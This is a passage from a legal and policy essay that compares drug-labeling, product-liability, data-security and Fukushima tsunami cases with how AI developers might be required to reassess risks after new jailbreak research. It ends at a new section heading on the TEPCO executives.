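The published paper didn't count, for three reasons. Boehringer submitted it after Knight's bleed, so it could not have helped her. The FDA had already found the link it described between drug concentration and bleeding. Before approving the drug, the agency estimated that a typical patient's yearly chance of a life-threatening bleed rose from 0.27% to 1.82% as concentration increased. Finally, the paper's conclusion matched what Boehringer had maintained all along.

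The draft did contain something new, but Quattlebaum held that it had not "revealed" a risk, because the scientists were still working and later reached a different conclusion. He warned against "a quick trigger" because, if preliminary views counted, companies might discourage frank discussion and unnecessary warnings might crowd out important ones. But he also said that some findings are clear at once, and that a company doesn't have to wait for peer review before acting on them. A firm conclusion might also count if a company hid it in bad faith, but he found no evidence of a firm conclusion or bad faith here.

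The worry about frank discussion is reasonable, and it applies to AI companies, whose staff often write speculative memos about risk. But the ruling leaves patients unprotected while a company decides, and Boehringer took 18 months to get from draft to submission. By then, many AI models would no longer be the newest on sale. The EU Code of Practice probably requires a faster response, since a complete internal draft with numbers could give a developer reasonable grounds for an update long before its authors settled their disagreements.

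### Old data in new documents

A recent article does not count as new information if it only repeats an old result. Tucker Ellis' *The 'Newly Acquired Information'* describes Dolin v. GlaxoSmithKline, in which an appeals court reversed a jury verdict because the 2011 article at issue used the same data as a 2006 analysis. The FDA already knew about those data.

A document can count as newly acquired information even if it contains no new data. Winston & Strawn's *The growing challenges to drug cos preemption defense* reports that another court accepted Pradaxa's European label as such, though the judge called it a "close call". The label drew on new risk analyses of a trial that the FDA had already seen, and it disclosed an elevated risk of major gastrointestinal bleeding for the first time. Quattlebaum had given no weight to a company document about the European label, because the FDA already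 knew of the link between concentration and bleeding that the document described.

Analyses that experts produce for a lawsuit generally don't count as known. Bexis (2025), on a blog by defence lawyers, collects rulings that say so, including one that rejected an expert's conclusions as "litigation-driven and unsupported by any published research". The reasoning is that courts should judge a company on the information it had at the time. That is fair to companies, but it fits awkwardly with the Phenergan decision, in which the company lost partly because it didn't do an analysis it could have done. An expert who does that analysis years later may be showing what the company would have found.

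Timing can also decide a case. A federal court in North Carolina ruled for Merck in litigation over its vaccine Gardasil. The law firm Dechert concludes from the ruling that plaintiffs must show both that newly acquired information existed and when it existed.

### When the regulator decides

Regulators may also disagree with a maker that wants to act on new research. Pfizer asked the FDA for permission to warn users of its contraceptive injection Depo-Provera about meningioma, a tumour in the membranes around the brain. The FDA at first refused because, according to NBC News' *FDA approves label change for Depo-Provera, adding brain tumor warning*, it considered that the available observational studies alone did not support a warning for products with that active ingredient. Pfizer then argued in court that this refusal barred the claims against it (Bolado, 2025, *Pfizer Says FDA Blocked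 Tumor Warnings For Depo-Provera*).

But Pfizer had also amended its application in June 2025, and on 12 December the FDA approved the warning. The Northern District of Florida (2026), which had heard argument on Pfizer's defence in September, then asked both sides for further briefs on what the approval meant. Even an expert agency can therefore change its mind within months about whether published studies justify action. A company that has reported a study and received a clear refusal has a much better excuse than one that withheld it.

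Since 2007 the FDA has also been able to order a labeling change. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), the law lists peer-reviewed literature among the sources of "new safety information", along with trials and reports of side effects. A new analysis of existing information can also count. The FDA generally uses this power only for serious risks, and it starts by writing to the company.

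| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The company proposes a new label or explains in writing why none is needed | 30 days from the FDA's letter |
| The FDA and the company discuss any disagreement | 30 days, unless the FDA extends it |
| The FDA issues an order if they still disagree | 15 days after the discussion ends |
| The company submits the label that the FDA has ordered | 15 days from the order |
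| The company appeals instead | 5 days |

Without an extension or an appeal, the process takes at most 90 days from the first letter to the submission of a new label. A company that disobeys can be fined up to $250,000 per violation, with a limit of $1 million in one proceeding. These fines are small for a large drug company, but the FDA can also seek to have the drug seized.

The deadlines begin only after the FDA decides that the information belongs on the label, and the law sets no time limit for that decision. Once the FDA has written to the company, a company that thinks the study changes nothing has 30 days to explain why. If it misses the deadline, the FDA can issue an order without any discussion. AI developers in the EU can judge a paper immaterial without telling the AI Office. The Office could make that judgement visible, with little work for either side, by sending a similar letter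 that names one paper and asks for a new assessment or the reasons for refusing one.

### Weekly searches in the EU

Another section of the eCFR requires American makers to review information about side effects promptly when they receive it. EU law also requires companies to look for it by monitoring the medical literature, and to keep their product information up to date with scientific knowledge. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates the supervision of medicines in the EU. Under its guidance on good pharmacovigilance practices, companies should search widely used databases such as Medline or Embase at least once a week, and should follow local journals in the countries where they sell the drug.

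If an article describes a suspected serious side effect in an identifiable patient, the company has 15 days to report the case after becoming aware of it. A company that searches weekly should find the article within seven days of it appearing in the database, so the report should reach regulators within about 22 days. The EMA also searches the literature itself for several hundred common active substances, so many companies don't each have to report the same article.

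AI developers have no such routine to follow, and the EU Code mentions literature reviews only as part of a full risk analysis. A weekly search would cost a frontier developer almost nothing and would prevent many arguments about when it became aware of a finding. Deciding what to search for is harder. A case report usually names the drug, but a paper on a new elicitation method may test one company's model and matter just as much to other companies. Developers would therefore have to search for methods and risks as well as their own product names.

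A duty to collect safety information is also of little use if the company doesn't assess what it collects. In 2012 British inspectors found that Roche had left about 80,000 reports from a support programme for American patients unassessed, including 15,161 reports of deaths. Nobody knew whether the medicines, rather than the patients' illnesses, had caused any of those deaths. The EMA opened an infringement procedure at the Commission's request. Its scientific review found no change in the balance between the medicines' benefits and risks, and the Commission closed the case without a fine. The case concerned patient reports rather than journal articles, but it suggests that European regulators may be lenient about a serious lapse in monitoring if the neglected information turns out not to change that balance.

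### Knowledge that a producer is presumed to have

Product liability law determines who pays when a product has hurt someone. It does not set out what companies must read, but in deciding liability it attributes knowledge to them whether or not they have read anything.

Under an EU directive of 1985, a producer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. It can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation was not enough to discover the defect. Britain's version of this defence depended instead on what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered". The European Commission sued Britain because that wording seemed to excuse any company that knew as much as its competitors.

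In Commission v United Kingdom (C-300/95), the European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in 1997 because it had not shown that British courts would misapply the directive. But the Court interpreted the development risks defence strictly. The relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research, whatever the customs of the industry, and the law presumes that the producer knows it. The only limit the Court accepted was that the knowledge must have been accessible when the product was put into circulation.

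Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the court, explained accessibility with an example from the Commission. In it, an American university researcher publishes a study in English in an international journal, while an academic in Manchuria publishes similar research in Chinese in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. Tesauro thought it unreasonable to hold a European manufacturer liable for not knowing about the Manchurian study.

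He was much stricter about research that does circulate. In his view, producers can't wait for scientists to agree, because even one isolated opinion that a product may be dangerous makes the risk foreseeable. This threshold is far lower than the Fourth Circuit's, partly because the consequences differ. A premature warning on a label affects every patient who takes the drug, whereas product liability only moves the cost of an injury from the victim to the company.

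The Manchurian exception has probably shrunk since 1997. A developer whose own model can translate a Chinese paper in seconds would struggle to argue that the language made the paper inaccessible. Unpublished research is a better example of inaccessible knowledge, as the English High Court suggested in A v National Blood Authority (2001). If OpenAI redacts a finding from an outside evaluator's report, Google could reasonably argue that the finding was inaccessible, but OpenAI could not, because it already knew about the finding.

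The same English case shows how narrow the defence is. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions, some before any test could identify infected bags. The court still refused the defence, because the blood services knew that some bags carried the virus. Similarly, a developer that acknowledges that every model probably has some universal jailbreak could not call the problem undiscoverable merely because nobody had yet found the particular jailbreak that caused the harm. Its better argument would be that a model isn't defective if its jailbreak is rare and takes a lot of effort.

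### A hosted model under the 2024 directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including, according to its recitals, AI systems and software used through the cloud. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The new directive keeps the defence of undiscoverable defects but extends the period it covers. Under the 1985 directive, a court looked at the state of knowledge on the day the producer put the product into circulation. Now the manufacturer must also show that nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was within its control, which includes being able to supply software updates. A kettle leaves its maker's control when it is sold, but a hosted model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can update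 it at any time until it is retired.

Suppose the hypothetical developer releases a model in January 2027. In June a university group publishes a universal jailbreak that takes little effort to use, and in August somebody uses it to get help making a poison and injures a neighbour. If the relevant date were still January, the developer might argue that the weakness was undiscoverable. With the longer period, the June paper counts against the developer. The neighbour would still have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury, which could be difficult if the same instructions were easy to find elsewhere. The attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability to the neighbour.

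If the injury had happened in May, before the paper was published, it would be less clear how the text applies. The developer still controlled the model in June, so on a literal reading the later paper would defeat the defence. Counting only knowledge from before the injury would be fairer, since the developer could not have acted on anything later. Courts will probably have to settle this.

A related defence protects a manufacturer that shows the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The defence does not apply if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the manufacturer still controls the product. A developer that reads about a serious jailbreak and does nothing therefore takes a considerable legal risk. But a better product does not by itself make an older one defective, so a claim could not rest only on a rival's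 stronger filters.

Open-weight models are harder to classify because it is debatable whether their developers are able to supply updates. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and by then users may have altered their copies.

The directive doesn't require developers to reassess anything, and it covers only part of the harm that worries AI regulators. Only individuals can claim, so the companies that attackers broke into with Claude's help in 2025 could not have used it. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data, but not for property they use only for work or data they use even partly for work. The 1985 directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical products with the same defect, at €70 million or more. The new directive doesn't allow such a cap, which could matter a great deal if one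 jailbreak injured thousands of people.

Claimants will also be able to obtain evidence that outside researchers cannot. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. For example, a court could order the developer to disclose its estimate of how many hours an expert would need to find a jailbreak, and when anyone at the company first read that it actually took ten minutes.

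## Data security: known vulnerabilities and the state of the art

Companies that hold personal data must keep up with new knowledge more often than drug makers, because researchers publish new software flaws every day. In the EU, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required "a level of security appropriate to the risk" since May 2018. Companies must consider the state of the art, the cost of a measure, the kind of data processing and the possible harm to people. The article gives only a few examples of measures, such as encryption, and doesn't define the state of the art. One example, a process for regularly testing and evaluating whether the security works, resembles a duty to reassess.

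American law is even vaguer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, relies largely on a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices that Congress passed in 1938. In both Europe and the United States, companies have learned what the law requires mainly from what happened to other companies.

### Two British penalties

On 22 June 2018 an attacker logged in to British Airways' network with the password of an employee of a cargo contractor in Trinidad and Tobago. The attacker broke out of the area meant for contractors, found an administrator's password in an unencrypted file, and in August altered the airline's website so that it sent copies of customers' card details to a lookalike address. British Airways did not notice the attack until an outsider reported it on 5 September, and then contained it within 90 minutes. The airline estimated that the attack affected about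 430,000 people.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), handled the case on behalf of the whole EU. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020) goes through the attack step by step and compares the airline's security with advice that was public at the time:

- The contractor's login needed only a username and password. An American standards body, NIST, had advised in 2016 using a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, whenever possible.
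- Intruders breaking out of the remote-access software was a known problem. The software's maker, Citrix, had published advice on preventing it in 2016.
- OWASP, a web security group, had warned in 2016 that attackers were very likely to exploit passwords written into files. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) repeated the advice against storing passwords in plain text in February 2018.
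- A testing feature that British Airways had left on by mistake had been recording card details since December 2015. The card industry's own standard told companies to keep as little of this data as possible.

British Airways' own policy had required a second proof of identity for all remote access since October 2017, eight months before the attack. Yet 13 of the 243 applications on its remote-access system didn't require one. The airline said it had made an exception based on a risk assessment, but it couldn't find a copy, so the ICO couldn't tell whether anyone had considered the risk, the cost or the state of the art. British Airways had in effect reached a conclusion about the risk and never reassessed it.

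Capita, an outsourcing company that administers pensions, had more specific warnings. Its most powerful administrator accounts could log in to ordinary machines, leaving traces of their passwords that an intruder could collect. In February 2018 the NCSC had advised companies to separate such accounts into tiers, so that someone who broke into a minor machine could not use it to reach the most important ones. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), penetration testers, who attack a network with its owner's permission, reported the weakness in parts of Capita's network in August 2022 and found it again in January and February 2023.

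On 22 March 2023 a Capita employee's computer downloaded a malicious file. Capita's systems raised an alert within ten minutes, but its staff took 58 hours to isolate the computer. The attacker needed less than five hours to gain control of a powerful administrator account, and a week later copied the personal data of 6.6 million people. For some of them, ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports, the data included details of criminal records. On the day of the break-in, Capita had fixed one of the problems the testers had found, but another was still open.

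As far as the ICO could establish, nobody had ever run a penetration test on the systems that lost data. Capita argued that it could not analyse its business units' test reports together because the units were largely independent, but its own policy required each unit to send its reports to a central security office. The ICO concluded that Capita as a whole knew or should have known of the weakness by August 2022.

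This reasoning applies readily to an AI developer that sells several models. If researchers report a jailbreak to one model's team, the developer can hardly claim that the teams behind similar models had no warning. The ICO also dated Capita's infringement from May 2018, when the GDPR took effect and the NCSC's advice was already public. By that count it lasted almost five years, much longer than the seven months after the first test report.

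### How the ICO calculated the fines

The law allowed a fine of up to 4% of British Airways' turnover, or about £489 million. In July 2019 the ICO proposed £183.39 million. The airline objected to the ICO's use of an unpublished draft procedure that based fines on turnover, and the ICO stopped using it. The ICO then set £30 million for the seriousness of the failures, without a formula. It took off 20% for mitigating factors, including the airline's quick response, and another £4 million because of the pandemic. The final fine of £20 million was about 0.16% of turnover.

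By 2025 the ICO had published guidance that made the steps easier to follow. It fined Capita's parent company and its pensions subsidiary separately:

| Step | Capita plc | Pensions subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | £96.9 million (4% of group turnover) | £48.4 million (2%) |
| Starting point for seriousness | £38.7 million (40% of the maximum) | £31.5 million (65%) |
| After aggravating and mitigating factors | £32.9 million | £25.2 million |
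| After a reduction for proportionality | £11.5 million | £8.8 million |
| After settlement | £8 million | £6 million |

The largest reduction, 65%, came at the step that depends most on judgement. The ICO gave several reasons, including that both fines arose from the same facts, that Capita had thin profit margins and that it had admitted the breach. The law firm Clifford Chance (2025) reports that the regulator was unsympathetic to the argument that such fines could hold back the digital economy. But the ICO also wrote that the reduction addressed its duty to consider economic growth, so the argument may have helped lower Capita's fine, even if it didn't help on liability.

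The small size of these fines may limit their effect on other companies. Capita paid £14 million, about 0.6% of its turnover, and the ICO acknowledged that tiering such a large network would have been complex and potentially costly. A company that compared only the fine with the cost of tiering, and ignored the damage from the attack, might have found it cheaper to wait. But it would still have faced a reasonable chance of a fine. Alston & Bird, another law firm, lists recent ICO actions against three other organisations for similar failings.

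### A modest reading of "state of the art"

The ICO found against both companies for lacking established protections, not for missing something new. It called the login protections that British Airways lacked "readily available and mature", and several of the other measures came free with the airline's operating system. In Capita's case, it relied on longstanding advice from Microsoft and the NCSC and on the many products that could have met the need.

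In these two cases the ICO needed little more than the lowest of the three German standards, generally recognised practice. It therefore did not have to judge disputes among experts, and the penalties were hard to call unfair. For the same reason, the cases are a poor guide to the EU Code of Practice, which requires much more. A regulator can fine a company for ignoring five-year-old advice without reading the law broadly, but neither penalty settles the much harder case of a developer that ignores a month-old paper on elicitation.

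British Airways complained that the ICO had applied an "unduly high standard" and relied on hindsight. The ICO agreed that a successful attack doesn't prove a breach of the law and that it must not reason purely with hindsight. It had to ask which risks the airline knew of or could reasonably have identified, and which measures it could and should have taken. It also accepted that the published guidance was not binding and that British Airways did not have to adopt every measure. But the airline had to have some adequate protection at each point, or a good reason for not having it.

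The ICO was less careful about hindsight with Capita. Soon after the attack, Microsoft helped the company lay the foundations for tiered accounts, and the ICO treated this as evidence that Capita could have done so earlier. That evidence is weak, because a company in an emergency will accept disruption and expense that it would reasonably avoid at other times. But the finding didn't depend on it, since Capita had the test reports and gave no reason for not having tiered its accounts.

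### Equifax and the patch that nobody checked

The FTC's best-known data security case began with a flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many companies used to build websites. In March 2017 its developers disclosed the flaw and released a corrected version. The same month, the US government's cybersecurity team, US-CERT, alerted companies including the credit-reporting agency Equifax, according to an FTC article for businesses. The flaw had a public identifier, CVE-2017-5638, so everyone could refer to it unambiguously.

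Equifax's security team ordered staff to patch every vulnerable system within 48 hours, but the company never checked that they had done so, according to the FTC's (2019) settlement announcement. Staff had missed a system that handled consumers' enquiries about their credit data. Equifax scanned for the flaw, but a summary of the complaint on JD Supra mentions "improperly configured vulnerability scanners". An inadequate search can therefore leave a company in almost as much legal trouble as no search.

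Attackers got in through the unpatched system in May, about two months after the alert. They found administrators' passwords in plain text and used them to move through the network. According to a news story on Vulners, Equifax discovered the intrusion on 29 July, after the attackers had apparently had access for nearly 12 weeks, and told the public in September. The breach affected about 147 million people.

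In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by the FTC, another federal agency and the states. Of this, $300 million went to a fund to help consumers, $175 million to the states and $100 million to the other agency in civil penalties. Equifax also agreed to add up to $125 million to the fund if the first payment proved too small, for a total of up to $700 million.

The FTC alleged that the company's security was unfair to consumers and that its privacy policy deceptively promised "reasonable physical, technical and procedural safeguards". AI developers that keep describing their safeguards as effective after a serious jailbreak could face a similar complaint.

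Equifax also accepted continuing duties that come closer to reassessment than anything in the FTC Act. Every year it has to assess internal and external risks and adopt safeguards against them, and its board has to certify that the company is complying. Every two years an outside assessor approved by the FTC examines its security programme. The assessor has to do independent sampling and specify the evidence for each conclusion, so it can't rely on managers' assurances alone.

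### A warning in advance

In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that many programs use to record their activity. Attackers exploited it widely. In January 2022, without waiting for a breach, the FTC (2022) warned that companies that failed to find and patch the flaw might be breaking the law. The warning gave the flaw's identifier, CVE-2021-44228, linked to the corrected version and to government instructions for finding affected software, and cited Equifax as an example of what could follow. The FTC added that it intended to pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against "similar known vulnerabilities in the future".

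The FTC's warning left little doubt about what companies had to do, but it set no deadline. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had ordered government departments to patch within days (Mintz, *FTC Warns Companies to Remediate Log4j Security Vulnerability*, 2022). That order did not bind private companies, but a company that took months would have had trouble explaining why it needed so much longer. The warning was also only a post on the FTC's technology blog giving the agency's reading of the law, which a court could have rejected.

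### Is it fair to punish companies under such a vague rule?

Companies have long objected that the FTC punishes them for breaking rules it never wrote. Two appeals courts have considered this objection and reached different results.

Hackers broke into the hotel group Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that the company had no firewalls at critical points, stored card data in readable text and let hotels keep default passwords. Wyndham argued that no regulation specified the security it needed. In FTC v. Wyndham (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the company had fair notice. Fair notice required only that Wyndham could foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair under the FTC Act, not that it could know in advance which practices the FTC would require.

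Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In effect, a company has to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose that a breach would cost its customers $50 million, and that a patch would cut the yearly chance of one from 10% to 2%. The patch prevents an expected $4 million of harm a year. If installing it takes $100,000 of staff time, failing to do so is hard to defend. Rebuilding the network every year for $10 million would not be worthwhile for the same benefit.

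The judges also noted that the FTC had published a security guide in 2007 and complaints against other companies, and that Wyndham had already been attacked once before the second and third attacks. A company in that position could hardly claim not to know that its security might be inadequate. The court did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, and the parties settled later in 2015.

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, had more success against the FTC. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file with information on about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair. It still threw out the order, because the order didn't tell the company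 to do or stop doing anything specific. A court asked to punish a violation would have had to decide for itself what a reasonable programme was.

The two decisions can be reconciled because Wyndham concerned whether a company could be liable under a broad standard, while LabMD concerned what the regulator could order afterwards. A legislature can use broad wording to keep up with technology, but a regulator's order must say what the company has to do if it is to be enforceable. Neither court's decision binds the EU's AI Office, but it would be wise to make its own orders specific. An order to retest a named model with a named method within 30 days would be much easier to enforce than an order to "keep assessments up to date", which would add little to the Code.

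Most companies never test these questions in court. Equifax and Capita settled, and British Airways did not admit liability. Much of the law on reasonable security therefore consists of what regulators alleged or found and what companies agreed to pay. These documents are useful to lawyers, but they are better evidence of what regulators expect than of what judges would uphold.

### How far the comparison with jailbreaks holds

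Suppose a government institute sends the hypothetical developer a universal jailbreak in March. The head of security orders a new filter within 48 hours, but nobody checks that it covers every version of the model, and in May somebody uses the jailbreak on a version that the staff missed. This is close to what happened at Equifax, and a regulator would have little trouble showing what the developer knew and when. Most jailbreaks are less convenient for a regulator:

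| | Software flaw such as Log4j | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A public identifier | Usually no identifier, and often many variants of one technique |
| Severity | A score on a widely used scale (10 out of 10 for Log4j) | No agreed scale, only proposals |
| Remedy | Usually a corrected version that removes the flaw | A new filter or more training, which may miss variants and block harmless requests |
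| Checking the remedy | Look up the version number or run a scan | Attack the model again, without ever ruling out another variant |
| Date of knowledge | The day of the public alert | Often the day of a private report or an obscure post |

Jailbreaks are easier for a regulator to deal with than conventional software flaws in one respect, because the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards for all users at once and so has less excuse for delay. Equifax and thousands of other companies each had to install somebody else's patch on their own machines. Open-weight models don't have this advantage.

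The difference in remedies matters most for reassessment. If Equifax had installed the corrected version of Struts, it would have removed that flaw and could have left its other assumptions alone. After a developer blocks a jailbreak, however, the discovery is still evidence of how easily people can find one. If AI regulators simply copied the FTC's approach to known flaws, developers might patch quickly without ever reconsidering their risk estimates.

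The British cases are a better model in this respect. The weaknesses at British Airways and Capita, such as administrator passwords stored in plain text and accounts with excessive privileges, had no CVE numbers, and no supplier could have patched them. The ICO instead established what the companies should have known from public guidance and from their own policies and test results. AI developers also have policies and test results. For jailbreaks, public guidance is the weakest of the three sources, because it is much easier to describe kinds of attack than to say how much resistance is enough.

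British Airways argued that the attacker might have found another way in even if its security had been better. The ICO considered this irrelevant because the fine was for the weaknesses, not the attack. An AI developer might make the same argument about jailbreaks, where it is stronger, because blocking one jailbreak may do little if an expert can find another within hours. But the developer would be conceding that its safeguards don't stop determined attackers for long. If its risk conclusion relied on those safeguards, the regulator would have good reason to ask for a reassessment.

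A public register of serious jailbreaks could make them somewhat more comparable to known software vulnerabilities. Each entry could list an identifier, a date, a severity score, the models affected and the time testers needed, while the working prompts stayed confidential. Security researchers already withhold details of many software flaws until a patch is ready. Jailbreak details might have to stay secret longer, because a complete fix may never arrive. A regulator could then require developers to test their own models against each new entry within, say, 14 days, and to record whether their estimate of an attacker's effort still holds. Checking that a developer had done this would be about as easy as checking whether Equifax had installed its patch.

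## Fukushima: the tsunami assessment of 2002

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had to deal with a government forecast that some experts doubted, whereas hardly any expert disputed the advice that the ICO fined British Airways and Capita for neglecting. In 2008 TEPCO calculated what the forecast meant for the plant, got an alarming result and asked an engineering society to study the matter further. The society had not finished when a tsunami flooded the plant on 11 March 2011 and three reactors melted down. Japanese courts have since disagreed about whether the forecast was reliable enough to require action.

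### From 3 metres to 15.7

When TEPCO ordered the first reactor in 1966, it based its tsunami defences on the waves from the 1960 earthquake in Chile, according to Nuclear Engineering International. This gave a design water level of 3.122 metres. The main buildings of Units 1 to 4 stood well above this level, on ground 10 metres above sea level. But the emergency generators for these units were on the ground floor or in the basement, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022). The generators had to keep the reactors cool if outside power failed, and a wave that reached the site could disable all of them at once.

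In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for calculating the largest tsunami a plant should expect. Engineers take the worst past tsunami for the site, model the fault that caused it, run the model many times with different details and use the highest result. TEPCO used the method and calculated a maximum water level of 5.4 to 5.7 metres. It then raised some pumps and, according to TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* (2011), made buildings more watertight. The method relied on past tsunamis and placed no source in the deep trench off Fukushima.

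Five months later the Earthquake Research Committee, a government body of officials and scientists, published its long-term assessment of that trench. It dealt with "tsunami earthquakes", in which the fault slips slowly, causing little noticeable shaking but a large wave. The committee counted three since 1600, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and put the chance of another in the next 30 years at about 20%. The count gives roughly the same figure, since three in 400 years is one every 133 years and, if they occur at random, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or 20%.

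The committee's conclusion about location was controversial. Two of the three earthquakes had struck off Sanriku, to the north, and one off Boso, to the south. The committee reasoned that one plate sinks under the other at a similar angle and depth along the whole stretch, so the next earthquake could happen anywhere on it, including off Fukushima.

Japan's nuclear regulator asked TEPCO about the assessment in August 2002. TEPCO consulted a member of the subcommittee that had prepared it, who reported having objected but said the group had still concluded that such earthquakes could happen anywhere. TEPCO told the regulator that the engineers' method did not assume such an earthquake off Fukushima and that it would handle the question with probability calculations. The regulator accepted this. In March 2003 the committee rated the reliability of its forecast C, or "slightly low", for both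 location and probability, because it had so few past earthquakes to work with.

In 2006 new guidelines required plants to withstand even extremely rare tsunamis, and the regulator told operators to recheck their existing reactors. TEPCO had an affiliated company model the 1896 earthquake as if it had happened off Fukushima, using the engineers' own numerical method. The result arrived around April 2008:

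| Year | Basis | Water level above the sea |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.122 m |
| 2002 | The engineering society's method | 5.4–5.7 m |
| 2008 | The government committee's assessment | Up to 15.707 m |
| 2009 | The engineering society's method with newer seabed and tide data | 5.4–6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 15.5 m |

### Three years of further study

The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reports that in July 2008 Sakae Muto, deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division, decided to refer the question to the engineering society. TEPCO had been examining possible defences against a wave of this size but stopped without choosing any.

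The society reviewed tsunami sources as part of a programme for the fiscal years 2009 to 2011 (JSCE, 2011). The Japanese fiscal year ends in March, so even a review that finished on time could have lasted until March 2012, almost four years after TEPCO had its figure. Based on the committee's numbers, the chance of a tsunami earthquake anywhere along the trench in that time was only about 3%, which may have made waiting seem safe.

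Some of TEPCO's work was real research. According to its own timeline (TEPCO, 2011), the company also received a draft paper on the Jogan tsunami of 869, ran a trial calculation and asked the society to consider that tsunami as well. It then searched the coast for sand and mud left by the tsunami and found none in southern Fukushima Prefecture. It told the regulator about the Jogan research in 2009 but did not report the figure of 15.7 metres until March 2011, days before the disaster.

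The earthquake on 11 March had a magnitude of 9.0 and cut off outside power. The tsunami then flooded almost the whole site, reaching a depth of up to 5.5 metres near the main buildings, or about 15.5 metres above sea level. The 2008 calculation had produced a similar maximum height but a smaller flood. The calculated wave reached 15.7 metres only at the southeast edge and stayed below 10 metres along the eastern side, so it would have left about 2.6 metres of water near Unit 4. The real wave came over the eastern side as well. The earthquake released more than 20 times as much energy as the one the committee had expected.

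### Would a sea wall have helped?

Thousands of evacuees sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act, and many of them won in the lower courts. In one case, the Fukushima court ruled that the state and TEPCO should have used the 2002 assessment to foresee a 15.7-metre wave (The Japan Times, 2017). The Sendai High Court agreed in 2020 that by the end of 2002 the minister in charge could have foreseen a wave higher than the site, and ruled that he should have used his powers by the end of 2006.

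The Supreme Court overturned that decision on 17 June 2022, with one of the four judges dissenting. The majority asked what would have happened if the minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the assessment, and did not decide whether the assessment was reliable enough to require action. TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to stop the wave it had calculated, and that wall would have protected mainly the southeast. The real tsunami would still have flooded the site from the east, so the court could not find that an order would have prevented the accident.

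This reasoning depends on a sea wall being the only defence anyone would have chosen. The majority thought it was, because Japanese plants had always relied on keeping water off the site and nobody seemed to have argued that this was insufficient. Justice Kanno, who agreed with the majority, added that no expert knowledge before the accident showed that watertight doors were a reliable defence against a tsunami. But he found it hard not to feel that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to check the assessment and consider protective measures.

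Justice Kusano applied a test more favorable to the evacuees. Even if no wall could have stopped the real wave, the state might still be responsible if its inaction would have led to a similar accident in the smaller earthquake that the committee had forecast. He examined the plant unit by unit and concluded that the plant would probably have survived, because the weaker shaking would not have cut the outside power lines. His conclusion relied partly on lucky coincidences, such as Unit 3 drawing power through Unit 2 that day because of construction work. Kusano wrote that he was horrified by how much depended on them, and thought they could be a strong reason to find that the state had breached its duty to act.

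Justice Miura, the dissenter, accepted the assessment as a reasonable basis for action. He argued that the C grade reflected sparse data, which is normal for rare earthquakes, and that the law required protection against rare disasters despite such uncertainty. In his view, a competently designed wall would also have protected the east side, because the same calculation showed waves of around 10 metres in front of that side and such models are never exact. He thought TEPCO should also have sealed the emergency generator rooms. He rejected the majority's argument about earlier practice, reasoning that the industry had not discussed flooded sites largely because nobody had taken the risk seriously. TEPCO had also kept the calculation from the public, so outside experts had little to discuss.

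Miura's last point is persuasive. If a court judges operators and regulators only by the defences that people discussed at the time, it rewards those that discouraged the discussion. The majority's caution about hindsight is more convincing about the wall itself, because if TEPCO had designed a wall strictly from the 2008 figures, it could easily have built it in the wrong place.

Later courts have followed the majority. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable (Japan's Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, 2024). The Supreme Court made that judgment and seven similar ones final on 22 January 2026 (MEXT, *今回御報告する訴訟の一覧*, 2026). On 2 September the Osaka District Court rejected another claim against the state, again because regulation would hardly have prevented the accident (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026).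 Two weeks earlier, 176 evacuees in Hokkaido had dropped their claim against the state and settled with TEPCO (The Japan Times, *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco*, 2026).

TEPCO itself still has to pay damages, and in October 2026 the Tokyo District Court awarded 212 residents ¥63 million, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상* (2026). But Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable without proof of fault, so such awards don't show that TEPCO should have acted on the assessment.

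### The cases against the executives

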